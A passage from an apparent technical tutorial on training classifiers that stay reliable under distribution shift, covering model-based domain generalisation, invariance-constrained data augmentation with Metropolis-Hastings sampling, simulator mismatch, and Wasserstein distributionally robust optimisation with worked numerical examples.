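| Ordinary | 73.3% ± 9.9 | 51.3% ± 0.4 |
| IRM | 60.9% ± 15.3 | 51.1% ± 0.4 |
| ARM | 62.1% ± 6.4 | 47.9% ± 0.3 |
| CORAL | 59.2% ± 15.1 | 49.6% ± 0.5 |
| Model-based | 94.8% ± 0.4 | 52.3% ± 0.5 |

The three other methods are also designed to handle new domains. IRM learns features for which the same final classifier is best in every domain, CORAL makes feature statistics similar across domains, and ARM learns to adapt to unlabelled test images. On Camelyon17, all three did worse than ordinary training. The model-based method beat ordinary training by 21.5 points, and its results varied far less between runs.

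Robey and colleagues attribute the gain to the generator's ability to vary colour and brightness, which account for much of the difference between these hospitals' images. That explanation also fits the gain of only one point on FMoW, since recolouring an aerial photograph doesn't make one region's buildings look like another's.

When Robey and colleagues replaced the learned generator with standard image changes, such as random brightness, contrast and colour shifts, the constrained classifier still did well, though it did best with the learned generator. *Out-of-Distribution Robustness via Targeted Augmentations* takes the manual approach further by randomising only the differences between domains that a person judges irrelevant to the label, and reports gains on Camelyon17 and on photographs from wildlife cameras.

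The wildlife photographs show why that judgement matters. The cameras differ in background, which is a distraction, and in habitat, which helps predict the animal. A generator that learns every difference between cameras will also change the habitat, and the invariance constraint then stops the classifier from using habitat.

### Coloured digits and drawings

ColoredMNIST violates the assumption that the domain doesn't affect the relation between image and label. Each digit has one of two colours, and the colour matches the label in 90%, 80% or 10% of images, depending on the domain. A quarter of the labels are deliberately wrong, so a classifier that ignores colour can reach at most 75% accuracy. Each column below shows accuracy on one domain after training on the other two.

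| Training | 90% match | 80% match | 10% match | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 50.0% | 50.1% | 10.0% | 36.7% |
| Ordinary, on generated images | 72.0% | 50.7% | 22.5% | 48.3% |
| Invariance as a fixed penalty | 73.3% | 73.7% | 27.2% | 58.1% |
| Invariance as a constraint | 73.7% | 68.4% | 63.5% | 68.5% |

The best of 13 competing methods averaged 40.7%. The generator turns a red 5 into a green 5, so a classifier that relies on colour violates the constraint.

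The comparison with the fixed penalty is better evidence for adapting the weight than the DALE experiments were, but it comes from only one test domain, the 10% domain. On the other two, the penalty did as well as the constraint or better. With the 10% domain held out for testing, colour was a strong clue in both training domains. The dual variable rose until the classifier stopped relying on colour, while the fixed weight was too small and left the divergence far above the margin, so a larger fixed weight might have worked too.

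PACS contains photographs, art, cartoons and sketches of the same kinds of object. The model-based method averaged 85.6% accuracy, compared with 83.0% for ordinary training and 83.7% for the best competitor. Nearly all of its gain over ordinary training came from sketches, where it reached 85.2% compared with 74.8%. Averaged over the other three domains, the two methods differed by 0.1 percentage points.

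### The worst of a known set of changes

Sometimes a developer knows which changes to expect but not how often each will occur. Hounie, Chamon and Ribeiro (2023), in *Automatic Data Augmentation via Invariance-Constrained Learning*, start from a list $\mathcal{G}$ of transformations, such as rotations, shears and changes of brightness, and limit the loss on the worst one for each image:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}\big[\ell(f_\theta(x),y)\big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{g\in\mathcal{G}}\ \ell(f_\theta(gx),y)\Big]\le c$$

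Ordinary data augmentation, which means training on randomly altered images, requires a probability for each transformation. The constraint works without these probabilities because, as in group DRO, a limit on the worst-case loss also holds for every mixture of the listed transformations, provided that they leave the label unchanged.

The worst transformation depends on the model, so this is an adversarial requirement with $\mathcal{G}$ as the perturbation set, even though no attacker is involved. Gradients are unreliable for finding the worst transformation, because four of the 16 kinds of transformation in the experiments have no usable gradient, such as reducing the number of colour levels, which changes the image in jumps.

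Hounie and colleagues therefore use Metropolis-Hastings sampling, which draws from a distribution by proposing random moves and accepting only some of them. They sample from a density that makes each transformation's probability proportional to its loss, the same over-smoothed density that DALE approximated with Langevin sampling. For each image, the sampler works as follows.

1. Draw a transformation $g$ uniformly from $\mathcal{G}$ and compute the loss $\ell(g)$ on the transformed image.
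2. Draw a second transformation $g'$, also uniformly, and compute $\ell(g')$.
3. Replace $g$ with $g'$ with probability
$$p=\min\Big(1,\ \frac{\ell(g')}{\ell(g)}\Big)$$
and otherwise keep $g$.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for the planned number of steps, then train on the image under the final $g$.

(The published formula that motivates the target density adds a penalty on concentration where it should subtract it. The sampler is unaffected.)

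### An accept-or-reject step with numbers

Suppose $\mathcal{G}$ has three members, and the current network's losses on one image are 0.1 after a brightness change, 0.4 after a rotation and 1.5 after a shear. The sampler starts at the rotation and proposes the brightness change, which it accepts with probability $0.1/0.4=0.25$. It draws a random number between 0 and 1 and gets 0.62, which is above 0.25, so it rejects the proposal and keeps the rotation.

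It then proposes the shear. The ratio is $1.5/0.4=3.75$, so $p=1$ and the sampler accepts.

The sampler always accepts a move from rotation to shear, and accepts a move back with probability $0.4/1.5$, or 27%. Moves in the two directions balance only when the sampler is at the shear 3.75 times as often as at the rotation. This is the ratio of their losses, so the rule produces the target density in the long run. The normalising constant cancels in the ratio and doesn't need to be computed.

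The sampler approaches the target like this:

| Steps | Brightness | Rotation | Shear | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 0.67 |
| 1 | 14.6% | 33.5% | 51.9% | 0.93 |
| 2 | 8.8% | 29.0% | 62.1% | 1.06 |
| Many | 5.0% | 20.0% | 75.0% | 1.21 |

The over-smoothed density is much more useful for a few transformations than for raw pixels, where it hardly differed from random noise. But the worst-case loss in the example is 1.5, so with a limit of 1.1, two-step sampling would wrongly place this image within the limit.

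Hounie and colleagues used two steps throughout. They estimated that this adds about one forward pass per training iteration compared with uniform augmentation, and no backward pass. As written, the algorithm needs the loss on three transformed copies to take two steps, but the proposals don't depend on one another, so the network can process the copies together.

A developer can compute the maximum loss exactly when checking the finished network. The experiments apply one main transformation at a time, at one of at most 30 strengths, so each image has fewer than 500 versions. Checking every version of 10,000 test images takes at most 5 million forward passes, about as many as the 50-step attack with ten restarts on Fashion-MNIST. An attack on pixels isn't guaranteed to find the maximum with any realistic amount of computation.

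### What invariance-constrained augmentation achieved

The main baseline was TrivialAugment, which applies one random transformation of random strength to each image. With the wider of two sets of transformations, the test accuracies were:

| Dataset and network | TrivialAugment | Constrained |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-40-2 | 96.24% | 97.05% |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28-10 | 97.51% | 97.85% |
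| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-40-2 | 79.96% | 81.19% |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-28-10 | 84.11% | 84.89% |
| SVHN, WideResNet-28-10 | 98.07% | 98.01% |
| ImageNet-100, 2.5% of the training images | 34.67% | 37.85% |
| ImageNet-100, 10% of the training images | 60.77% | 62.45% |

The gains are small where accuracy was already high and larger where training data were scarce, but all were measured on ordinary test images. Hounie and colleagues designed the method to improve accuracy within the training domain, and they chose the constraint levels by cross-validated accuracy. The table therefore shows that the constraint regularises a network well, but it gives little evidence of how the network would perform on images from a hospital's new scanner.

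Hounie and colleagues also compared their sampler with uniform sampling at equal constraint levels and found lower test error with their own. This comparison mixes the effect of the sampler with the effect of the constraint's strictness, because uniform sampling produces lower losses and so satisfies the same level more easily. At the loosest levels, its dual variable fell to nearly zero, so the network had stopped training on transformed images by the end. A fairer test would give uniform sampling a stricter level. More sampling steps raised the training loss without changing the test loss much, so they had little reason to sample more accurately, but someone who needs the constraint itself to hold has more reason to do so.

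Strict constraint levels slow training. Some dual variables were still changing after 200 epochs, the usual training length. Tripling the number of epochs lowered the training loss and widened the gap between training and test performance, but the constraint losses hardly changed.

The dual variables give useful information about the data, as the relaxations did in the previous section. On randomly shifted MNIST digits, a simple network's final dual variables were 3.2 for rotation and 4.2 for scaling, but only 0.3 for translation, the transformation built into the dataset. A large dual variable can therefore be a sign that a transformation doesn't suit the data.

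This warning can mislead when the shift is still to come, because the developer can't tell from the training data whether a transformation is mistaken or merely new. If the current scanner never rotates images but the next one will, the rotation constraint may have a large dual variable because the training data contain no rotated images. Hounie and colleagues' resilient learning, which relaxes constraints automatically, would then loosen the one that matters most.

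### When the simulation is wrong

The guarantees of constrained learning apply to the distribution that the constraint samples come from. If a simulator generates those samples, the guarantees do not directly cover the real shift, and simulating more samples only makes the estimate of expected loss under the simulated shift more precise.

In the toy model from the first section, the nominal loss is $\theta^2$ and the loss on real shifted data is $(\theta-1)^2$, which must not exceed 0.25, so the right answer is $\theta=0.5$. Suppose the simulator understates the shift, so that the simulated loss is $(\theta-0.8)^2$. Training then settles at $\theta=0.3$, where the simulated loss is 0.25 but the real one is 0.49, nearly twice the limit. If the simulator overstates the shift, so that the simulated loss is $(\theta-1.2)^2$, training settles at $\theta=0.7$. The real loss is then only 0.09, but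 the nominal loss is 0.49 instead of the 0.25 it would be at $\theta=0.5$.

When the loss lies between 0 and $B$, the expected loss on real data exceeds the expected loss on simulated data by at most $B$ times the total variation distance between the two distributions. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any event. For example, if the error rate on simulated images is 5% and the distance is 0.1, the error rate on real images is at most 15%. Nobody can estimate this distance without real data, and for images it is hard to estimate even with real data.

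Simulators can also fail by changing the label, as when a generator repaints a tumour as healthy tissue. The invariance constraint then teaches the classifier to ignore the difference between tumour and healthy tissue. Robey and colleagues show generated images that keep the visible cell patterns, but they concede that a learned generator can't be expected to capture all the variation in unseen domains. They measured invariance on Camelyon17 using generated versions of training images, which confirms that training enforced the constraint but not that the generator imitates the fifth hospital. The classifier's 94.8% accuracy on that hospital's images is the evidence for that, and it is indirect.

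### How well recent simulations match

Recent work with generative models supports the view that whether simulated data help depends on how well they match the target domain. *Beyond Real Data* (2025) describes a segmentation experiment on medical images from two sources, with MIAC as the training domain and NeuroRx as the target. A diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise in steps, produced between a quarter and eight times as many synthetic images as real ones. The experiment compared fully generated images, expected to match the target closely, with images from an earlier stage (timestep 300), expected to match it less well.

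Generated images close to the target improved segmentation significantly. When they were far from it, adding more real images from the training domain could work better, but if that domain was also far from the target, neither was likely to help. This is the most direct test of the mismatch among these studies, but the diffusion model had learned from NeuroRx images, and a hospital still waiting for its scanner has no equivalent images to train on.

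*SGN* (2026) has the same limitation. Its generator learns to place examples with the same label close together, then uses a representative dataset from the target domain to produce new training examples. The method outperformed its baselines on image and tabular data, which suggests that the generated data match the real shift usefully but doesn't measure how close the match is.

Researchers can measure a simulator's errors exactly by using a second simulator in place of reality. *Empirical Analysis of Sim-and-Real Cotraining of Diffusion Policies for Planar Pushing* (2025) did this for a robot that learns to push objects from camera images. It introduced six kinds of mismatch, including wrong colours, a displaced camera and a wrong centre of mass. A policy trained on simulated data with no physics mismatch did 15.5% better than one trained with the mildest physics mismatch tested. The data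 came from a hand-built simulator, not a generative model, but the result suggests that a policy can learn the wrong behaviour from images that look right.

For deployment, it is useful to compare the loss on simulated data with the loss under the real shift. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) estimates a deployed model's current performance under an observed shift by transforming labelled reference data to imitate that shift. Treating changes in the population separately from changes in how the model's input features are produced generally made the estimates more accurate in controlled tests. The method is for testing models, not training them, and it requires observations of the shift.

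A developer without such observations can still check the simulation against past shifts. With data from five hospitals, they can train the generator and the classifier on four, compare the loss on simulated images with the loss at the fifth, and repeat this for each hospital. If the simulated loss is typically 0.1 too low, they can tighten the constraint level by at least that much. The new scanner may differ more from the old ones than they differ from each other, so it is still worth testing the classifier on the first labelled images from the new scanner. With 500 images and an error rate near 10%, the standard error of the measured rate is about 1.3 percentage points.

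## Protecting against every nearby distribution: Wasserstein robustness

A simulator commits the developer to one guess about the new scanner. To depend less on that guess, the developer can require the limit on the loss to hold for every distribution close enough to the training data. This is distributionally robust optimisation (DRO). Group DRO takes the worst of a few known groups, whereas here the developer protects against a whole neighbourhood:

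$$\mathbb{E}_{P}[\ell]\le c\quad\text{for every distribution }P\text{ with }W(P,D_0)\le r$$

$W$ measures the distance between two distributions, and $r$ is the radius of the neighbourhood. If the distribution of the new scanner's images lies within this radius, the limit covers it, even though nobody has seen or simulated those images. The requirement's practical effect depends on how the developer measures distance.

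### Moving probability mass

The Wasserstein distance is the lowest cost of turning one distribution into another by moving probability mass. A transport plan $\pi$ specifies how much mass goes from each starting point $z_0$ to each destination $z$, and $d(z,z_0)$ is the cost of moving one unit of mass between them:

$$W(P,D_0)=\inf_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{(Z,Z_0)\sim\pi}\big[d(Z,Z_0)\big]$$

If $d$ is the ordinary distance, $W$ is the average distance that the mass travels under the plan that minimizes this average. Suppose one distribution puts half its mass at 0 and half at 1, and another puts half at 0 and half at 3. The best plan moves half the mass from 1 to 3, so $W = \frac{1}{2} \times 2 = 1$.

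Other measures, such as the KL divergence, compare the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same outcomes. A KL neighbourhood of the training data contains only reweightings of the training examples, so a model that classifies every training example correctly makes no errors on any distribution in it. As Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017) point out in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, a Wasserstein neighbourhood also contains distributions over data that never appeared in training.

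### A cap on each move or a cap on the average

Suppose a classifier correctly labels four equally likely points that lie at distances of 0.05, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.9 from its decision boundary. A point that reaches the boundary counts as an error.

If an adversary may move each point by at most 0.1, only the nearest of the four points reaches the boundary, so the error rate is 25%.

Now suppose the adversary may move the points by 0.1 *on average*. It spends this budget where errors are cheapest:

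1. Moving the nearest point costs $0.25\times0.05=0.0125$ and leaves 0.0875.
2. Moving the second point costs $0.25\times0.3=0.075$ and leaves 0.0125.
3. Moving all of the third point would cost 0.125, which is too much. The remaining budget pays for a mass of $0.0125/0.5=0.025$.

The error rate is now $25\%+25\%+2.5\%=52.5\%$. The last 2.5% comes from moving a tenth of the third point's mass across the boundary and leaving the rest in place. An adversary that had to move each point whole would reach only 50%.

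Between these two cases lies a family of distances that cap the average of the $p$-th power of the distance. A larger $p$ makes long moves more expensive:

| Limit of 0.1 on | Worst-case error |
|---|---|
| The average distance ($p=1$) | 52.5% |
| The root mean square distance ($p=2$) | 35.4% |
| The fourth root of the average fourth power ($p=4$) | 26.2% |
| Every distance ($p=\infty$) | 25% |

Limiting how far each input can move describes an attacker who alters every input slightly. Limiting the average distance moved also covers a shift that changes a few images a lot and leaves most unchanged, such as an occasional scanner fault.

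### When adversarial and distributional robustness coincide

With a cap on each move, the familiar adversarial loss is a worst case over distributions:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_0}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\ell(f_\theta(x+\delta),y)\Big]=\sup_{P:\,W_\infty(P,D_0)\le\varepsilon}\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\big[\ell(f_\theta(x),y)\big]$$

The condition $W_\infty(P,D_0)\le\varepsilon$ means that some transport plan turns $D_0$ into $P$ without moving any mass farther than $\varepsilon$. *Better Safe Than Sorry* (2021) states the result as a lemma and credits it to Staib and Jegelka and to Zhu and colleagues.

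If the adversary moves every image to its worst allowed perturbation, the new distribution lies within $\varepsilon$ of the original, so the right side is at least as large as the left. Conversely, every distribution within $\varepsilon$ comes from moving images by at most $\varepsilon$, and no such move can raise an image's loss above its maximum over allowed perturbations, so the right side is also no larger than the left.

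The equality holds only if the adversary cannot change labels and the worst-case loss has a well-defined average. *Adversarial flows* (2024) enforces the first condition by making the transport cost of moving mass to another label infinite. *The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk* (Pydi and Jog, 2022) explains that the second can fail for a sufficiently irregular classifier, because the set of images that an attacker can push across the boundary may not have a probability under the usual (Borel) rules. An upper semi-continuous loss that is bounded above avoids this problem. A network with a continuous loss meets this requirement on images whose pixel values lie in a fixed range.

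A limit on the loss under adversarial perturbations of up to $\varepsilon$ also holds for every natural shift that moves each image by at most $\varepsilon$ and keeps its label. But a model that handles one such shift can still fail under a different change of the same size. The worst distribution in the neighbourhood depends on the model, so the developer faces an adversarial sampling problem even if natural shifts are the only concern.

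*Better Safe Than Sorry* applies the result to tampered training data. If someone altered the training images by at most $\varepsilon$, the original distribution lies within $\varepsilon$ of the altered one. The adversarial loss on the altered images is therefore an upper bound on the ordinary loss on the original ones.

### From distributions to single examples

For deep networks, Sinha and colleagues consider the problem with a fixed radius intractable. They replace the budget with a price $\gamma$ that the adversary pays per unit of transport cost:

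$$\min_\theta\ \sup_P\Big\{\mathbb{E}_P[\ell]-\gamma\,W(P,D_0)\Big\}$$

The adversary still chooses among all distributions, but duality reduces this to one search per example:

1. Describe each distribution $P$ by a plan that moves mass from the training points to new places. The adversary then maximises the average of $\ell(\theta;z)-\gamma\,d(z,z_0)$ over all plans.
2. With a shared budget, moving one point further would leave less for the others. With a price there is no such link, so the adversary can choose the best destination for each starting point separately.
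3. The whole expression therefore equals $\mathbb{E}_{D_0}[\varphi_\gamma(\theta;Z_0)]$, where
$$\varphi_\gamma(\theta;z_0)=\sup_z\big\{\ell(\theta;z)-\gamma\,d(z,z_0)\big\}$$

A second formula recovers the fixed radius:

$$\sup_{P:\,W(P,D_0)\le r}\mathbb{E}_P[\ell]=\inf_{\gamma\ge0}\Big\{\gamma r+\mathbb{E}_{D_0}\big[\varphi_\gamma(\theta;Z_0)\big]\Big\}$$

The duality behind DALE introduced a density over perturbations for every image, but here the only dual variable is the number $\gamma$.

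The four points confirm the formula. The minimum is at $\gamma=2$, where moving the first point gains $1-2\times0.05=0.9$, moving the second gains 0.4, and moving the third gains zero. The average over the four points is 0.325, and adding $2\times0.1$ gives 0.525. Because moving the third point gains zero, moving it and leaving it are both optimal for the adversary. If it stays, the error rate is 50% and the transport cost is 0.0875. If it moves, the error rate is 75% and the transport cost is 0.2125. Unless the third point is split, no value of $\gamma$ gives a transport cost of exactly 0.1.

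A developer can also use the second formula to keep the expected loss at or below a limit $c$ for every distribution in the neighbourhood. The limit holds if $\gamma r+\mathbb{E}_{D_0}[\varphi_\gamma]\le c$ for some $\gamma$, so a single constraint replaces infinitely many, with $\gamma$ as an extra variable to optimise. Sinha and colleagues instead fix $\gamma$ in advance, as in the penalty method, and do not prescribe the radius $r$.

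### Why a high price makes the search easy

The loss may have many peaks, but subtracting a steep enough bowl centred on the original example leaves only one.

In the toy model, the loss is $(\theta+\delta)^2$. Suppose $\theta=0.5$, and the adversary may choose any $\delta$ with a penalty of $\gamma\delta^2$. The adversary maximises $(0.5+\delta)^2-\gamma\delta^2$, which curves downward only if $\gamma$ is above 1. The maximum is then at $\delta=0.5/(\gamma-1)$.

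| Price $\gamma$ | Worst $\delta$ | Loss there |
|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | 2 | 6.25 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.125 | 0.39 |
| 11 | 0.05 | 0.30 |

If the penalty coefficient is 1 or less, the adversary can increase its payoff without limit by moving further away. The loss is barely above its unperturbed value of 0.25 when the coefficient is 11.

In general, suppose the gradient of the loss changes at a rate of at most $L$ as the input moves. The squared distance curves upward at a rate of 2, so any $\gamma$ above $L/2$ makes the search strongly concave, with a single peak that gradient ascent reaches quickly. (Sinha and colleagues state the condition as $\gamma>L$, because they assume only a curvature of 1 for the cost.)

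This requires a smooth network. The common ReLU activation has a kink at zero, so no finite $L$ exists. Sinha and colleagues prove that finding the worst perturbation for a ReLU network is NP-hard, and they recommend smooth activations such as the exponential linear unit (ELU).

The training algorithm draws an example $z_0$, runs gradient ascent on $\ell(\theta;z)-\gamma\,d(z,z_0)$ over $z$ starting from $z_0$, and updates the weights on the perturbed example. In the experiments, each gradient ascent took 15 steps, and training took 5 to 10 times as long as ordinary training, about the same as other adversarial methods. When the penalty $\gamma$ is large enough, the algorithm converges to a stationary point at the usual rate for non-convex training.

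### The certificate

The dual formula holds for the best $\gamma$, so any other $\gamma$ gives an upper bound on the worst-case loss. Sinha and colleagues turn this into a certificate. With high probability, for every model, radius and price at once,

$$\sup_{P:\,W(P,D_0)\le r}\mathbb{E}_P[\ell]\ \le\ \gamma r+\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\varphi_\gamma(\theta;z_i)+\epsilon_n$$

where $\epsilon_n$ allows for sampling error.

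The bound is tightest at the radius the adversary uses under penalty $\gamma$. In the toy model with $\gamma=2$, the adversary moves by 0.5, a squared distance of 0.25, and $\varphi_\gamma=0.5$. Without $\epsilon_n$, the certificate is $2r+0.5$. At $r=0.25$ this is 1, which equals the worst-case loss. At $r=0.01$ the certificate is 0.52 and the worst-case loss is 0.36, and at $r=1$ they are 2.5 and 2.25.

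As in the earlier learning guarantees, $\epsilon_n$ depends on the complexity of the model class. Sinha and colleagues concede that it may be too large for security-critical uses, and they leave it out of their plots. They suggest computing the bound on test examples instead. This removes the $\epsilon_n$ term, but the bound then covers only distributions near that test sample. If the developer fixed the model and $\gamma$ beforehand, a standard concentration inequality extends the bound to the full distribution. For losses between 0 and 1 and 10,000 test examples, adding 0.012 to the bound is enough for 95% confidence.

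Computing $\varphi_\gamma$ is harder, because the certificate requires its exact value and gradient ascent is guaranteed to find this only when the objective is concave. On MNIST, the objective was concave for 98% of the training images. For the rest, gradient ascent may have underestimated the loss, as a weak attack does, so the plotted certificate is an estimate rather than a proof.

### Digits and a balancing pole

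Sinha and colleagues trained an ELU network on MNIST using Wasserstein robustness, with $\gamma$ of about 0.37, and compared it with networks trained adversarially using PGD or simpler gradient attacks. All the networks classified at least 99% of clean test images correctly. Under small PGD attacks, the Wasserstein-trained network made the fewest errors, whether the attack limited the Euclidean length of the perturbation or the change per pixel.

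Halving the penalty on perturbations let the adversary make larger ones. The adversary's search was no longer concave for over 10% of the data, and the method's advantage over the others became less apparent. Under large per-pixel attacks, the network trained with this method did worse than networks trained against such attacks.

A second experiment tested a change in the environment instead of an attack. In the cart-pole task, a program pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole balanced for up to 400 steps. During robust training, an adversary altered the system's next state, with a penalty based on how far it moved the state. Sinha and colleagues then changed the physics, by a factor of 2 for the pole's mass or length and a factor of 5 for gravity.

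| Environment | Steps balanced, ordinary training | Steps balanced, robust training |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 399.7 | 400.0 |
| Heavier pole | 150.1 | 334.0 |
| Shorter pole | 245.2 | 400.0 |
| Stronger gravity | 189.8 | 398.5 |

Robust training helped under all three of these shifts. The program was a table with 450 discretised states, so the result doesn't show that a deep network would gain as much. The experiment compared robust training only with ordinary training, and simply varying the physics during training might also have worked.

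### The limitation to small perturbations

Sinha and colleagues say that their method becomes a heuristic when the adversary has a large budget. In *Brenier Meets Adversarial Training*, Abdollahpoorrostam, Cuturi and colleagues (2026) argue that for ordinary networks, the penalty $\gamma$ needed to make the adversary's search concave is so large that the adversary hardly moves the examples, and training reduces to ordinary training. When the search is concave, an example moves by at most the length of its loss gradient divided by $2\gamma-L$. If $L$ and $\gamma$ were both a million and the gradient had length 1, no example could move by more than a millionth.

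With a realistic penalty on transport, the search again has many local maxima, and Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues look for better ways to approximate its solution. They first observe that an optimal adversary reaches its set of adversarial points with the smallest possible average squared distance. Suppose it moves one point from 0 to 3 and another from 1 to 2. The squared distances are 9 and 1, an average of 5. Swapping the destinations produces the same adversarial points with an average of 4, so the first plan can't be optimal. Running gradient ascent separately from each example avoids such crossings in one dimension if the steps are small, but not in two or more dimensions.

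They offer two remedies. One alternates gradient ascent on a batch of examples with a step that reassigns the destinations to minimize total transport. The other trains a second network to move the examples and restricts its form so that it reaches its destinations with the least possible transport. The second network gave the strongest robustness overall on CIFAR-10 and on control tasks with uncertain physics. Neither remedy restores the certificate, however, because a plan that minimizes transport can still miss the points where the loss is highest.

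### Limiting how fast the loss may grow

Choosing a radius draws a sharp line, with full protection inside and none promised outside. Robust satisficing, which Long and colleagues proposed in 2023, limits how fast the loss may grow with distance instead. The developer names a reference loss $\tau$, somewhat above the best achievable loss on the training data, and minimises the fragility $k$ subject to

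$$\mathbb{E}_P[\ell]\le\tau+k\,W(P,\hat D_0)\quad\text{for every distribution }P$$

where $\hat D_0$ is the training sample. A small $k$ means that the loss rises slowly as the data drift away. By the duality above, the condition is the same as requiring the average of $\varphi_k$ over the training sample to be at most $\tau$. So $k$ is the adversary's price again. Sinha and colleagues fix the price and minimise the loss, while robust satisficing fixes the loss and minimises the price. For the classifier with four points, a reference level of 32.5% gives $k=2$, so a shift with an average move of $w$ raises the error rate to at most $32.5\%+2w$. At $w=0.1$ this is the 52.5% found earlier.

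*Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts* (Li, Mao and colleagues, 2026) compares the two approaches by their loss on a specific shifted distribution rather than on the worst one. Let $D$ be the distance between the training and target distributions, and let $L$ now be the fastest rate at which the loss itself can change with the input. Leaving out sampling error and the terms that the methods share, the bounds on the excess loss are as follows.

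| Method | Bound on excess loss |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | $L\,D$ |
| DRO with radius $r$ | $L\max(0,\,D-r)$ + penalty that grows with $r$ |
| Robust satisficing with $\tau$ set $\epsilon$ above the best training loss | $k\,D+\epsilon$ |

DRO removes the part of the shift that its neighbourhood covers. Robust satisficing replaces $L$ with a smaller number, $k$. Both methods incur a penalty in exchange.

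Their simplest example has a decision $x$ between 0 and 1 and a loss of $|1-xz|$. In training, $z$ is always 1. Ordinary training picks $x=1$, and so does DRO for any radius below 1. Robust satisficing with $\epsilon=0.6$ picks $x=0.4$. If $z$ moves to 3, the first two methods have a loss of 2 and robust satisficing has a loss of 0.2. If $z$ stays at 1, the first two methods have no loss and robust satisficing has a loss of 0.6.

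In this example, DRO's penalty is $r$, so its bound is the larger of $D$ and $r$, which is never below the bound for ordinary training. Covering the shift improves the bound only when the best model on the training data is less sensitive than $L$ implies. Robust satisficing has a better bound than ordinary training when $D$ exceeds 1.

The better method depends on what the developer knows about the shift. Li and colleagues simulated a shop that stocks two products before it knows the demand, and shifted the average demand by a known amount in 500 random directions. DRO, with its radius set to that amount, generally had lower losses than robust satisficing, which did worse than ordinary training overall. In a second simulation, ten stores could order stock early or pay more for emergency orders later, and the planner knew that demand would rise but not by how much. When early orders were cheap,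 robust satisficing had the lower cost if the planner greatly underestimated the rise, and DRO ordered far too much if the planner overestimated it.

### Choosing the radius

Many rules for choosing $r$ account for sampling error by making the neighbourhood just large enough to contain the true training distribution with high probability. For data in $d > 2$ dimensions, the general theory gives a radius proportional to $n^{-1/d}$, so halving the radius takes $2^d$ times as many examples. This factor is 1,024 for ten dimensions and has 925 digits for a small colour image with 3,072 values. *Learning the Center and Radius of Wasserstein Ambiguity Sets* (2026) lists less cautious alternatives, including statistical calibration, bootstrapping (repeatedly resampling the data) and validation on held-out examples.

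Li and colleagues stress that a radius that shrinks as the sample grows protects against overfitting. It does not protect against a new scanner, because collecting more images from the old scanner does not reduce how much the new scanner's images differ from them. The radius for a shift has to be based on knowledge of that shift, such as the distances between existing hospitals' images.

*A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) suggests conformal prediction as another starting point for choosing the radius. Conformal prediction uses held-out examples to find a threshold that a new example's score will stay below with a chosen probability. The size of its correction gives a rough scale for the radius, but does not guarantee that the neighbourhood contains the true distribution, because it controls only one quantile of the scores.

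Euclidean distance is also a poor measure of natural changes to images. Darkening every pixel value of a small colour image by 0.1 moves the image by 5.5, though a person would hardly mind the change. The largest perturbation in the CIFAR-10 comparisons, 8/255 per pixel, moves it by at most 1.7. A radius that covers the slightly darker scanner therefore also covers attacks three times as large as those that defeat most networks on a large share of images. The developer can avoid this by choosing a transport cost that is low for uniform darkening and high for other changes, but this again requires a guess about the shift.

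### The charge of excessive caution

Critics argue that Wasserstein DRO protects against distributions that nobody should expect. Under a cap on the average distance moved, moving 1% of the mass by 10 counts the same as moving all of it by 0.1. The adversary can therefore create a few extreme cases even when the cap is small.

This matters most when the developer cares about rare, severe outcomes. Suppose losses follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 1, and the adversary may move them by up to 0.1 on average. The worst 1% of losses average 5.6, and the adversary can raise that average by 10 if it changes only those losses. The worst 0.1% average 7.9, and the adversary can raise that average by 100. *EVT-Based Rate-Preserving Distributional Robustness for Tail Risk Functionals* (2025) proves that this increase grows faster than the original risk as the outcomes become rarer, and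 proposes a neighbourhood in which the worst-case risk grows at the same rate as the original.

*On Over-Conservatism Under Low-Probability Extreme Events* (2026) finds a related problem in planning capacity for a power network. Transport cost limits how far probability mass moves, but not the relative change in an event's probability. When the data included a rare extreme event, the worst-case distribution raised its probability to 8.5%, out of proportion to its small share of the data. The paper proposes adding a KL term to limit relative changes. Some increase is reasonable because rare events are the hardest to estimate from a sample, but its size should reflect that uncertainty rather than the distance to the nearest ordinary case.

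Other replies keep the Wasserstein distance but remove implausible distributions. In *Comparative Analysis of Two-Stage Distributionally Robust Optimization over 1-Wasserstein and 2-Wasserstein Balls*, Byeon (2025) favours the squared distance, which penalises long moves more heavily. A limit of 0.1 on the root mean square distance lets the adversary move 1% of the mass by at most 1, while the same limit on the average distance would allow a move of 10. In Byeon's stock-ordering problem, using the squared distance led to better-informed decisions. In *Distributionally Robust Optimization over Wasserstein Balls with i.i.d. Structure*, Kharitenko, Fochesato and colleagues (2025) consider several uncertain quantities that are independent and follow the same distribution. They let the adversary change that distribution but not make the quantities depend on one another. The smaller neighbourhood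 is no longer convex, so they solve a sequence of easier problems that approaches the original.

DRO can also fail by leaving the decision unchanged. In their shop simulation, Li and colleagues had to restrict the neighbourhood to normal distributions, because the usual neighbourhood, which caps the average distance, gives the same order as ordinary training. The adversary does the most harm by increasing demand, and this adds the same amount to the expected loss whatever the shop orders, so the developer reports a high worst-case loss but the best order stays the same.

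Whether the caution is excessive depends on what causes the shift. If an attacker is looking for the classifier's weakest points, the worst case is a fair description of what will happen. A natural shift, such as one caused by a scanner, isn't chosen to produce errors, so the worst case may be far from anything the hospital will see.

### Generating the worst case

Recent work uses generative models to sample the worst-case distribution. Sinha and colleagues' search finds one adversarial example for each training example and has to start again for every new input. A transport map is a function $T$ that takes any input to its adversarial version. Once a developer has trained a network to represent it, each new sample takes a single run of the network. The network learns $T$ by maximising

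$$\mathbb{E}_{D_0}\big[\ell(\theta;T(Z_0))-\gamma\,\|T(Z_0)-Z_0\|^2\big]$$

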